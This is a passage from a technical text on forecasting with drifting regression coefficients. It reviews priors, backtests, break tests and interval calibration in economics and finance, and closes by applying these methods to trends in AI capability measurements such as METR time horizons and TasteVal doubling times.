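Across all four horizons, estimating κ improved five of the twelve forecasts, and the larger fixed value worsened ten. The choice of prior clearly matters, but the results do not show that estimating it is reliably better than using a borrowed one.

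Their simulations support estimating κ more strongly. With 350 observations and coefficients that followed smooth waves, estimating κ reduced the error in 11 of the 12 coefficients, in one case by almost three quarters. When the coefficients were constant, it did almost no harm. The forecasts improved by only 1% to 11%, however.

### Priors that favour constant coefficients

The usual prior for a drift variance, the inverse gamma distribution, gives almost no probability to values very close to zero, so every coefficient moves at least a little. Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus (2022), in *Sparse Bayesian State-Space and Time-Varying Parameter Models*, show the effect on a simulated series of 200 observations with two constant coefficients. They raised the assumed drift variance of both coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.001, which increases the typical movement over the series from 0.014 to 0.45.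 The intervals became much wider, and it was no longer possible to tell whether the coefficients were constant.

Their remedy begins by rewriting each coefficient as

coefficient(t) = starting value + √q × z(t)

where z is a random walk whose steps have variance 1. Here √q plays the same role as an ordinary regression coefficient, and the coefficient on the left is constant if √q is zero. Statisticians already have priors for regressions in which most predictors are useless. These shrinkage priors put a lot of probability near zero but leave room for a few large values, and Frühwirth-Schnatter and Knaus apply them to √q.

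They tested this on quarterly US inflation from 1964 to 2015, using 18 coefficients. Under the inverse gamma prior, the coefficients seemed to move a lot. Under the triple gamma, the strongest shrinkage prior, they concluded that only one changed. The estimated outcome noise also rose, because movements that counted as drift under the other priors now counted as noise. The split between drift and noise can therefore depend on the prior, even when the data are the same.

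This advice conflicts with that of Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues, who recommend a prior that excludes zero so that the forecaster does not mistake slow drift for no drift. The better choice depends on the number of coefficients and how much harm each mistake does. For a single trend that matters over decades, wrongly estimating zero drift removes the largest part of the error bar. With 18 coefficients, a little false drift in each adds up to a lot of estimation error.

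*Triple the gamma* (2019) acknowledges that shrinkage has its own limitation. Setting a variance to zero fixes the coefficient for the whole record, so a coefficient that changes in only one decade fits neither the fixed nor the time-varying category. Later versions, including *The Dynamic Triple Gamma Prior as a Shrinkage Process Prior* (2023), let the amount of shrinkage vary over time. In *Fitting time-varying parameter models via partially noncentered parametrizations*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the accuracy of a fast approximate method for fitting triple gamma models. Faster methods make it easier to refit a model often or try several priors, but they add no information about q.

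### Averages over the coming decades

Drift matters most in long-range forecasts, where there is the least data to measure it. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, forecast average US growth and inflation from 2014 to 2039, using quarterly data starting in 1947. The record has about 270 observations but fewer than three separate 25-year periods.

Müller and Watson reduced each series to its mean and 12 weighted averages, which trace waves lasting about 11 years or more. They discarded faster movements because these say little about the long run and can mislead a model that fits them closely. A parameter d then describes how long changes last. At d = 0 the series varies around a fixed mean, at d = 1 it follows a random walk, and in between shocks fade very slowly. For inflation, the best-fitting value was 0.65, about ten times as likely as zero.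 For growth in output per person, everything from −0.4 to 0.2 fitted reasonably well. (Below zero, faster growth later makes up for past shortfalls.)

The table gives three 90% ranges in per cent a year. The first assumes a fixed mean. The second averages over values of d from −0.4 to 1, with equal prior weight on each. The third widens the second until it has at least 90% coverage under every pattern of persistence considered.

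| | Fixed mean | Unknown d | Widened range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person | 0.9 to 3.0 | 0.7 to 3.0 | −0.3 to 3.0 |
| Inflation | 1.4 to 5.7 | −1.8 to 6.5 | −2.6 to 6.8 |

For growth, only the lower end moves much, partly because growth was slow at the end of the record and should stay slow for longer if the series is more persistent.

The argument for the widened range comes from the wandering-mean model. Coverage was hardest to maintain when a small random walk was combined with much larger noise, because the noise hides the slow movement that dominates in the long run. In the worst case, a 90% range that averages over d covers only 81% of outcomes.

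Economic data cover too few decades to test such ranges directly, so Müller and Watson used daily financial data over shorter periods. They used 260 days of data at a time to forecast the average of the next 130 days. The table shows how often the 90% ranges contained the outcome.

| | Stock returns | Squared returns | Treasury bill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean | 88% | 69% | 24% |
| Unknown d | 92% | 84% | 73% |
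| Widened range | 93% | 88% | 85% |

Ignoring drift did almost no harm to forecasts of stock returns but severe harm to forecasts of interest rates. The widened range came closest to 90% coverage for both persistent series but still fell short. Müller and Watson add that no method can protect against future breaks of arbitrary size.

### Pooling and knowledge of causes

One reply is that a forecaster can usually pool many series instead of relying on one, as Farmer and Lafond did with 53 technologies. If the series have the same ratio of drift to noise, the forecaster can divide each one's squared difference between halves by its noise variance, add up the results, and test the total.

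In the running example, three independent series of 100 observations raise the power to detect drift from 52% to 84%. If each series had only 17 observations, reaching 80% would take about 250 series. Each short series adds little because slow drift has hardly had time to accumulate.

Pooling also requires the series to move independently. If a recession shifts all of them at once, 250 series may contain little more information than one. And because pooling estimates the typical drift, it is useful for a new series only if there is no reason to think that series is unusually steady or unstable. If one coefficient in 18 moves, as in the inflation model, the average drift is too high for 17 of them and too low for the other. A shrinkage prior handles such a mixture better, because it lets the model use all the coefficients to estimate how common movement is while still allowing a few to move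 a lot. But the mixture may differ between settings, so using an American value of κ for Europe is risky.

Knowing what might have caused a change can help a forecaster tell drift from noise. A forecaster who knows that a law changed on a certain date can test that date alone, without the higher threshold required for a search across many dates. This advantage disappears if the forecaster first notices a jump in the chart and then looks for an event to explain it, since some event usually falls near any date.

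A measured cause helps more, because the forecaster can include it in the model and predict some of the drift. This works only if the link between cause and outcome is steadier than the original relationship and the forecaster knows how the cause will change. In 1986, a Treasury forecaster could have predicted from the Building Societies Act that consumer spending would rise relative to income, but not by how much, because the earlier data came from a period when credit was harder to get.

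## Does allowing for drift improve forecasts?

A forecaster who cannot measure drift can still allow for it and check in a backtest whether the forecasts improve. A method can bring the point forecasts closer to the outcomes, make the intervals better calibrated, or do both. Intervals are well calibrated if they contain the outcome about as often as their stated probability, so 90% intervals should contain it about 90% of the time.

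The table shows the difference in the running example (σ = 10, q = 1) for forecasts twelve periods ahead. Its nominal 95% intervals include noise and estimation error but not drift.

| Target and method | Typical error | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, average of 100 observations | 12.1 | 90% |
| One outcome, Kalman filter | 11.0 | 93% |
| Underlying mean, average of 100 observations | 6.8 | 23% |
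| Underlying mean, Kalman filter | 4.6 | 66% |

Adding the drift variance to the intervals would raise all four coverage figures to 95% without changing the point forecasts. Switching from the average to the filter makes the forecasts more accurate, but the intervals remain too narrow unless they include drift. Most backtests of changing coefficients score only the point forecasts, so there is much less evidence on calibration.

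### Instability in 76 American series

Stock and Watson compared tests for instability with forecasts in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (working paper 1994, journal version 1996). They used 76 monthly series on the US economy from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They regressed each series on its own past values, then on its own past values and those of one other series, which gave 5,700 pairs.

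The largest-F test rejected stability for half of the single series at the 5% level and for about 60% of the pairs at the 10% level. Nyblom's test rejected it for more than 70% of the pairs. Inflation and interest rates were the least stable, while business failures and government finances showed little sign of change.

Stock and Watson then used data up to the end of 1978 to forecast each month from 1979 to 1993, one month ahead. They tried coefficients fixed at their 1978 values, recursive estimation (re-estimating every month from all past data), rolling windows of ten and twenty years, and random-walk coefficients with four assumed speeds of drift. They tried each approach with and without the second series, for a total of sixteen methods.

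Frozen or recursive coefficients gave the smallest squared error in 57% of the pairs of series. Drifting-coefficient models that used both series were best in only 10%, usually by a small margin, and the fastest drift speeds were rarely best. Evidence of instability before 1979 did not help identify the pairs where adaptive methods would do well.

Freezing the coefficients occasionally hurt accuracy, however. Recursive estimation was much safer. With both series included, its squared error was within 1.4% of the best method's in half the pairs and within 8.7% in 99% of them. Stock and Watson sometimes count recursive estimation as adaptive, which makes adaptive methods look more successful. But recursive estimation gives old and new observations equal weight and is the usual way to estimate a constant relationship.

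Estimation error can explain why widespread instability produced such small gains. Each regression on two series had 13 coefficients: a constant and six past values of each series. Estimating k coefficients from m observations adds roughly kσ²/m to the squared forecast error, where σ² is the noise variance. With a ten-year window (120 months), that is 11% of the noise variance. With recursive estimation, where the record grew from 240 to 420 months, it averages 4%. The shorter window therefore improves the forecast only if it reduces the error from drift by more than 7% of the noise variance.

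A shorter window also discards data on coefficients that are not moving. Suppose the predictors are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and only one of the k coefficients drifts. The best window is then

m ≈ √(3k)·σ/√q

In the running example, the best window is 17 observations with one coefficient and 62 with 13. Using the best window instead of all 100 observations reduces the squared error of a one-period forecast by 17% with one coefficient and by about 3% with 13.

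### Inflation up to three years ahead

Changing coefficients did much better in a smaller model and at longer horizons. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Structural Change*, D'Agostino, Gambetti and Giannone (2009) forecast US inflation, unemployment and the three-month interest rate from 1970 to 2007, using only the data available at each date. Their vector autoregression used Primiceri's prior and let both the coefficients and the size of the shocks follow random walks.

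The table gives the squared error of each method divided by that of a naive forecast. The naive forecast was no change for unemployment and the interest rate, and the past year's average for inflation.

| Forecast | Constant, all data | Constant, last ten years | Changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one quarter | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.86 |
| Inflation, one year | 1.37 | 1.22 | 0.62 |
| Inflation, three years | 1.93 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
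| Unemployment, one year | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Unemployment, three years | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Interest rate, one year | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.92 |
| Interest rate, three years | 1.03 | 1.32 | 0.84 |

Allowing the coefficients to change more than halved the squared error of year-ahead inflation forecasts, compared with the constant model. It helped less with interest rates, and the constant model forecast unemployment better at both of the longer horizons. The ten-year window was a poor substitute for modelling the change, perhaps because forty quarters is too little data to estimate the seven coefficients in each equation well.

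The inflation forecasts were for average inflation over the whole horizon, which helps explain why the gain was larger at one year than at one quarter. Averaging the outcome reduces the noise but leaves the error in the estimated mean. In the running example, replacing the average of 100 observations with the Kalman filter lowers the squared error by 18% when the target is the next outcome and by 52% when it is the average of the next 12. For the average of the next 120, the reduction is 32%, because much of the error then comes from future drift, which a better estimate of today's mean cannot remove.

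Only part of the gain came from the drifting coefficients, because the constant model also kept the size of the shocks constant. The results also depended on the speed of drift. When D'Agostino and colleagues cut the prior drift variances to a tenth, the one-year ratio worsened from 0.62 to 0.74 for inflation but improved from 0.78 to 0.70 for unemployment.

They also discarded any estimated coefficients that would make the variables explode. Keeping them raised the three-year ratio for the interest rate from 0.84 to 1.21, which turned a gain over the naive forecast into a loss. For the point forecasts, they held the coefficients at their latest estimates over the whole horizon. The backtest therefore shows the benefit of allowing for past drift, but it does not test whether the model predicts future drift correctly.

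### Breaks that leave forecasts unchanged

The tests in the 76-series study were a poor guide to forecasting partly because a change in a coefficient is not the same as a change in forecasting performance. Rossi shows the difference with several examples.

Let the outcome be y = βx + e, where x averages zero and the noise e has variance σ². A forecaster who ignores x and always predicts zero has an expected squared error of

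σ² + β² × variance of x

A forecaster who knows β has an expected squared error of σ². The table starts from one case and changes it in two ways.

| Case | β | Variance of x | σ² | Error ignoring x | Error using true β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Coefficient doubles, predictor varies less | 2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Coefficient constant, predictor varies less | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

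A break in the coefficient β is neither necessary nor sufficient to change forecast performance. If β doubles and the predictor's variance falls to a quarter, the forecasts with and without the predictor perform exactly as before. If only the variance falls, the error from ignoring the predictor drops from 9 to 6, and the advantage of using it shrinks from 44% to 17%.

A forecaster who missed the doubling and kept using β = 1 would have an error of 6, which is worse than 5 but still much better than ignoring x. In general, keeping an outdated coefficient is better than dropping the predictor if the true coefficient is more than half its old value, and worse if it is less than half.

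A predictor that improves forecasts of American growth in one period can worsen them in another. *Structural Stability and Models of the Business Cycle* (Stock, 2004) reports results for the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Adding it to an autoregression for GDP growth multiplied the squared error of forecasts four quarters ahead by 0.48 in 1971–1984 and by 2.51 in 1985–1999. Growth also became much steadier between the two periods, which reduced the error of the plain autoregression and made any given mistake about the term spread larger relative to it. The ratios alone therefore do not show how much the relationship between the term spread and growth changed.

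Rossi advises tracking forecasting performance over time instead of testing the coefficients. A single average can hide large changes in performance. For example, a constant forecast of average growth is too low in booms and too high in recessions, but the errors can cancel, making the forecast appear unbiased. But recent performance is also noisy. Stock notes that simple rules, such as using whichever model did best over the past two years, tend to forecast poorly because they often pick a model that did well by chance. Averaging the forecasts of many models is more promising if their relationships change at different times.

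### Testing for a forecast breakdown

A forecaster can also compare a model's later errors with its errors in the data used to estimate it. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, turned this comparison into a formal test. For squared errors, the test checks whether the later average is higher than the average in the estimation period. If the later performance is significantly worse, they call it a forecast breakdown.

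Some loss of accuracy outside the estimation sample is normal even if the relationships don't change, because the fitted coefficients partly follow the noise in that sample. With k coefficients and m observations, the average squared error is about σ²(1 − k/m) inside the sample and σ²(1 + k/m) afterwards. With 13 coefficients and 120 observations, the average squared error would be about 24% larger after the sample than inside it, even without drift.

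Slow drift is hard to detect this way. In the running example, the average squared error around the mean of 100 observations is 115.7, and one period ahead it is 134.8. A single squared error has a standard deviation of about 190, so the gap of 19 would reach two standard errors only after about 400 independent forecasts.

Giacomini and Rossi found a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation from the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment. They linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. If a breakdown comes from changed coefficients, re-estimating them may improve the point forecasts. If the outcome has only become noisier, new estimates won't help, and the forecaster needs wider intervals. In both cases, intervals based on the old residuals are too narrow.

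### The dispute over stock returns

Whether changing coefficients improve forecasts is most contested for stock returns, where even a good predictor explains very little. Goyal and Welch's 2008 study found that most models that had forecast well in the past, especially during the oil shock of the early 1970s, had since done worse than the historical mean. Rossi's charts show that the successes were limited to certain periods. For example, the ratio of companies' book value to market value fitted returns well in the mid-1950s but missed the large falls of the early 2000s.

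These failures could mean that the relationships changed, in which case a flexible model might recover them. Dangl and Halling found that letting coefficients change improved forecasts, mostly in recessions, which supports that view. Investors may also remove a pattern by trading on it, and Rossi cites evidence that some trading rules stopped working shortly after publication. But a researcher who tries enough predictors will find some that worked only by chance, and in those cases there is no relationship for a flexible model to recover.

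A real relationship may be too weak to improve forecasts if it lasts only a short time. Estimating one extra coefficient from m observations adds about σ²/m to the squared error, so the predictor has to explain more than about 1/m of the variance to improve the forecast. A predictor that explains 0.5% of the variance in monthly returns needs more than 200 months of data, or nearly 17 years. If the relationship lasts only three years, estimating the coefficient from monthly data adds more error than the predictor removes.

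In the *Internet Appendix for “Pockets of Predictability”*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann use daily data, which provide many more observations in a short period. They fit a regression to the observations near each date and compare its forecasts with the historical mean. A "pocket" is a period in which the local regression appears to have the smaller squared error. With the Treasury bill rate as the predictor, the regression was more accurate than the historical mean inside most pockets and less accurate outside them. A forecaster would therefore gain only by recognising a pocket while it lasted and returning to the historical mean afterwards.

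Such a claim depends on when the data became available, because a real forecast can use only earlier observations, but the general formula in the appendix weights observations on both sides of a date. Farmer and colleagues describe the forecasts in their comparison as real-time. A published replication has since cast doubt on the pockets of predictability they reported, and Farmer and colleagues have published a reply. They also acknowledge that an omitted predictor could make the coefficients seem to change. The case for short-lived predictability in stock returns is therefore much less secure than the case for drift in inflation.

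### Coefficients driven by observed variables

Random-walk coefficients adjust slowly after a sudden change, because the filter has to infer the movement from noisy outcomes. Hardy and Korobilis (2025), in *Learning from crises*, instead tie the movement to indicators that forecasters can observe, such as consumer sentiment, credit spreads and measures of economic uncertainty. Each coefficient follows

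θ(t) = θ(t−1) + γZ(t−1)

where Z is the list of indicators and γ sets how far each one moves the coefficient. If C(t) is the running total of past indicator values, the coefficient equals a starting value plus γC(t). The model then becomes an ordinary regression that includes the predictors and their products with C(t), so it needs no Kalman filter for the coefficients. A shrinkage prior pulls most of the γ values towards zero.

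The model was tested on monthly US data from 1985 to November 2023 and quarterly euro-area data from 1975 to the third quarter of 2024, by forecasting the second half of each record. The table gives squared errors relative to those of a constant-coefficient model fitted by least squares. Both random-walk models and the indicator model also let the size of the noise change.

| Forecast | Constant | Constant, changing noise | Random walk, Primiceri's prior | Random walk, shrinkage prior | Indicators |
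|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation, 3 months | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| US inflation, 24 months | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.04 |
| US industrial output, 3 months | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Euro-area GDP, 1 quarter | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Euro-area GDP, 4 quarters | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Euro-area inflation, 1 quarter | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.68 |
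| Euro-area inflation, 8 quarters | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

For US inflation three months ahead, the indicator model's squared error was 18% lower than that of the random-walk model with the shrinkage prior and 7% lower than that of the random-walk model with Primiceri's prior. At 24 months, the indicator model still beat the random-walk model with the shrinkage prior, but it did slightly worse than the one with Primiceri's prior and both constant-coefficient models. For euro-area inflation one quarter ahead, the indicator model was by far the worst in the table.

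Much of the improvement in the output forecasts came from letting the noise change. For euro-area GDP one quarter ahead, doing this with constant coefficients lowered the ratio from 0.90 to 0.54, and adding the indicators lowered it further to 0.39. Four quarters ahead, the indicators added almost nothing. A model with changing noise can treat an extreme quarter as unusually noisy and give it little weight, whereas under least squares that quarter shifts all the coefficients. Researchers who compare a fully flexible model with a fully constant one can therefore attribute to drift a gain that came from handling outliers.

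The indicators helped in a way that adding them as ordinary predictors did not. A model that condensed them into one extra predictor had a ratio of 1.02 for US inflation at three months, or 0.95 with changing noise. In the simulations, accuracy depended heavily on whether the indicators were informative. With 100 observations and coefficients that switched between regimes, pure-noise indicators gave squared errors in the coefficients 1.2 to 2 times those of a random-walk model. The larger sets of indicators that signalled when the coefficients changed cut the errors to between 0.23 and 0.63 times those of the random-walk model.

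Hardy and Korobilis chose their real indicators partly because these had captured important past breaks. A forecaster in 2005 could not have known which indicators would register the financial crisis or the pandemic, so the backtest probably overstates how much the model would have improved forecasts at the time. The model also makes it harder to forecast further ahead, because its coefficients depend on future values of the indicators.

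### The pandemic and the inflation that followed

Both records include the pandemic and the inflation of 2021 to 2023, which affect the average squared error much more than interval coverage. The US backtest covers about 233 months. If one month's error is 15 times the usual size, its squared error is 225 times the usual, almost as much as all the other months combined. That month nearly doubles the average squared error, but it is only one miss for a 90% interval and lowers coverage by less than half a percentage point.

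A lasting rise in inflation has a more even effect. If the intervals missed in 24 consecutive months and otherwise covered 90% of outcomes, total coverage would fall to about 81%. The average squared error might hardly change if each miss were moderate. A backtest that includes both episodes therefore needs to report the timing of the misses as well as their number.

Hardy and Korobilis scored both their point forecasts and the tenth and ninetieth percentiles of their forecasts. Their model did reasonably well at the ninetieth percentile, especially for inflation. At the tenth, which has to reflect the risk of a collapse in output, simpler models with constant coefficients often did better on the US data. These scores average over calm and turbulent years, so they do not show how often each model's intervals contained the outcome during the pandemic or the inflation surge.

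In the euro-area data, the indicator model's intercept for inflation shifted upwards after 2020, while the intercepts in both random-walk models stayed nearly flat. The random-walk models allowed for drift, but their priors kept it small. If the estimated drift variance is too low, including it in a forecast interval gives little protection against a large shift.

Professional forecasters had similar trouble with earlier recessions. Rossi compares US growth with the average probability distribution they gave a year earlier. Outcomes generally fell within the distribution in normal times, but the forecasters were far too optimistic before the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009.

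### Where flexibility pays

The strongest evidence that letting coefficients change improves point forecasts is for US inflation one to three years ahead, in a small model with decades of quarterly data. The level of inflation changed a lot over those decades, and averaging over a year or more removed much of the noise. The evidence is weak for monthly forecasts from regressions with many coefficients. For unemployment, the model with constant coefficients did better at all but the shortest horizon. For stock returns, the gains depend heavily on the period and the predictor.

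Whether discarding old data helps depends on the sample size relative to the speed of drift. If the record is shorter than the best window (17 observations in the running example, or 62 with 13 coefficients), the forecaster has no reason to discard data, even if the forecaster knows the relationship is changing.

Intervals need to allow for drift with far fewer observations than the forecasts themselves do. With 17 observations of a wandering mean, the plain average is the best equally weighted forecast. Someone who assumed a constant mean would make the same forecast, but would quote a standard error of 2.4. The typical error for the mean twelve periods ahead is 4.8, so their nominal 95% interval would contain that mean only 68% of the time.

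## An example from AI: trends in what models can do

Forecasts of AI capability combine several of the difficulties described so far. The record begins in 2019 and contains fewer than twenty leading AI models, the measurements are noisy, and the pace of progress may have changed at least once. The best-known measure is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures difficulty and is unrelated to the forecast horizon h. In March 2025, leading models had time horizons of around 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

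### From test results to a time horizon

The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. An AI model attempts each task several times and passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

chance of success = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β]

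Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on half-hour tasks and a third of the time on four-hour tasks.

The error bars come from a bootstrap, which imitates repeated sampling by drawing from the data at random, with repeats allowed. METR draws groups of similar tasks, then tasks within those groups, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the error bars span the middle 95% of the fitted horizons.

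The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the original paper's main authors wrote for METR that they had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Only 14 tasks in the test took people eight hours or more, so the upper end depended on very few results. When METR (2026) raised that number to 31 in January, the estimate became 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

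Newer models soon reached the limit of the longer test too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

### Errors in the level and in the growth rate

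The bootstrap accounts for the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts, but not for errors in the measured times humans take, which are large. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the horizons of the leading models by about 30%, though the size of the correction is very uncertain. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent horizons by up to 35%.

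Many of these errors hardly affect the growth rate. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, their logarithms all shift by the same amount, so the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human times to the calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

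An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it can make steady progress look like acceleration. For example, the people timed on the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than those timed on easier ones. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

The interval for a single AI model also contains no information about whether the trend has changed, because METR fits each model separately, without using release dates. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The interval for the resulting doubling time assumes one growth rate for the whole period.

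### Signs of a faster trend

The estimated doubling time depends on the starting year and the tasks. The table gives METR's figures in days, with 95% intervals where METR reported them. The long trend for the expanded test uses the earlier estimates for models from before 2023.

| Leading models since | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
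| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The familiar statement that the doubling time fell from seven months to four compares the first row with the later ones. The interval for the trend since 2023 included the long-run figure of 196 days with the original tasks but not with the expanded ones, so changing the tasks considerably strengthened the case for a faster trend. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which changes the quantity being measured.

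The figures since 2024 rest on even fewer models. *METR Time Horizons* notes that only six data points supported METR's first suggestion of a speed-up. Researchers also chose the later starting years after seeing the chart, which weakens the evidence for a break in the trend.

A second source of evidence is *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on one scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The paper fits two straight lines to the leading models' scores over time, with the meeting point chosen to best fit the data. The lines meet in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. Going from GPT-4's score to GPT-5's would take three years at the first rate and a year and a half at the second.

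Ho and colleagues also estimated how their scale relates to METR's time horizons. By that estimate, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months, close to METR's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from unrelated data, because the two measures cover many of the same AI models, and a few unusually strong releases would make both trends steeper.

The 1.95-fold increase fell just short of the doubling that Ho and colleagues require to call a change an acceleration. In simulated data without any acceleration, their method found one 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. They recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

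One plausible cause of the break is training models to reason at length before answering. Such models appeared in September 2024, and Ho and colleagues found that a trend fitted just before then would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. But they estimate that the break came five months before these models appeared, so the new training method can't fully explain it unless the estimated date is wrong.

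### A break date estimated with its uncertainty

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, handled an apparent break more carefully. Their benchmark measures how well an AI model designs experiments and interprets the results on eight machine-learning problems. A separate AI coder, the same in every run, carries out the experiments. Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. A model's compute multiplier is 2 if it needs half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score.

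They tested 20 models, 17 of them leading models at their release, with six runs per problem. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The errors for different models are highly correlated because they were all tested on the same problems. A problem that happens to suit AI raises every model's multiplier, so the trend is more certain than the result for any one model.

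A single exponential trend fitted poorly, with the multipliers above the line at both ends of the record and below it in the middle. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore applied Chow's test at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To allow for having tested many dates, they ran the same search on 3,000 simulated records with no break. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F this large.

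The doubling time was 14.0 months before the break and 3.0 months after it. Only six leading models came before GPT-5.2, so the earlier doubling time is poorly known, with an interval from 6.6 to 54 months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated an interval for the later doubling time of 2.3 to 4.8 months with the break fixed at 11 December, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when they searched for the break again in each of 1,000 bootstrap samples. The search returned 11 December in only 48% of the samples.

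The difference between the intervals is larger when doubling times are converted into yearly growth. At 3.0 months per doubling, the multiplier rises 16-fold in a year. The interval with a fixed break date implies growth of 6 to 37 times, and the one with a re-estimated date implies 5 to 133 times. Treating the break date as known therefore understates the upper limit on a year's growth by a factor of more than three.

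The wider interval covers uncertainty from the choice of problems, the variation between runs, the comparison of old models with new ones, and the date of the break. It does not cover the chance of another break. If the doubling time went back to 14 months, the multiplier would grow only 1.8-fold in a year, well below the bottom of the range. A forecaster would have to add the chance of another break separately, as in the models with future breaks.

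Jaffe and Sherburn show how much this omission can affect a forecast. They put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up AI research, and assumed that this rate would continue. The probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They describe such results as naive extrapolations.

Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final scores in the same runs, ignoring how quickly each model reached them. On that measure, capability doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period. The largest F again came at GPT-5.2, but it was not significant (p = 0.12). With so few models, this is weak evidence of a constant rate, but it shows that the fall in doubling time from 14 months to 3 applies to how quickly models reach a given score and may not apply to the quality of the final result.

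### Three shapes for the same record

Even if the trend has no break, several kinds of curve fit the record. The doubling time stays constant in exponential growth and gets shorter with each doubling in faster-than-exponential growth. A sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential at first and then levels off.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the results from METR's expanded test. All four fit the past results almost equally well. The table shows when three of them reach each 50% time horizon, with 95% intervals for the longer horizon.

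| Curve for the logarithm of the horizon | One month | 125 years | Interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. That interval is valid only if growth is exponential, which the data can't establish. All the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

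The argument for faster-than-exponential growth is theoretical. An AI that could do anything a person can would have an unlimited time horizon, so horizons would eventually have to grow faster than any fixed exponential. The METR author who described the limits of the measure considers this a good argument but says there is little evidence about how the growth would speed up. In the AI Futures Model, changing only the assumption about this speed-up moves the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

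The time scale may also distort the shape. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's.

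This is another possible explanation for part of the apparent acceleration. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and its successors' horizons had to pass through the flat stretch. Steady gains in ability would have made the horizon grow unusually fast there. The explanation doesn't apply beyond 30 minutes, where difficulty again rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

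### Forecasts of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was 6 June 2025. The curve reaches half its ceiling at that point. Leading models had horizons of between an hour and a half and two hours at the time, so the curve levels off at between three and four hours, a prediction that could be checked against later models.

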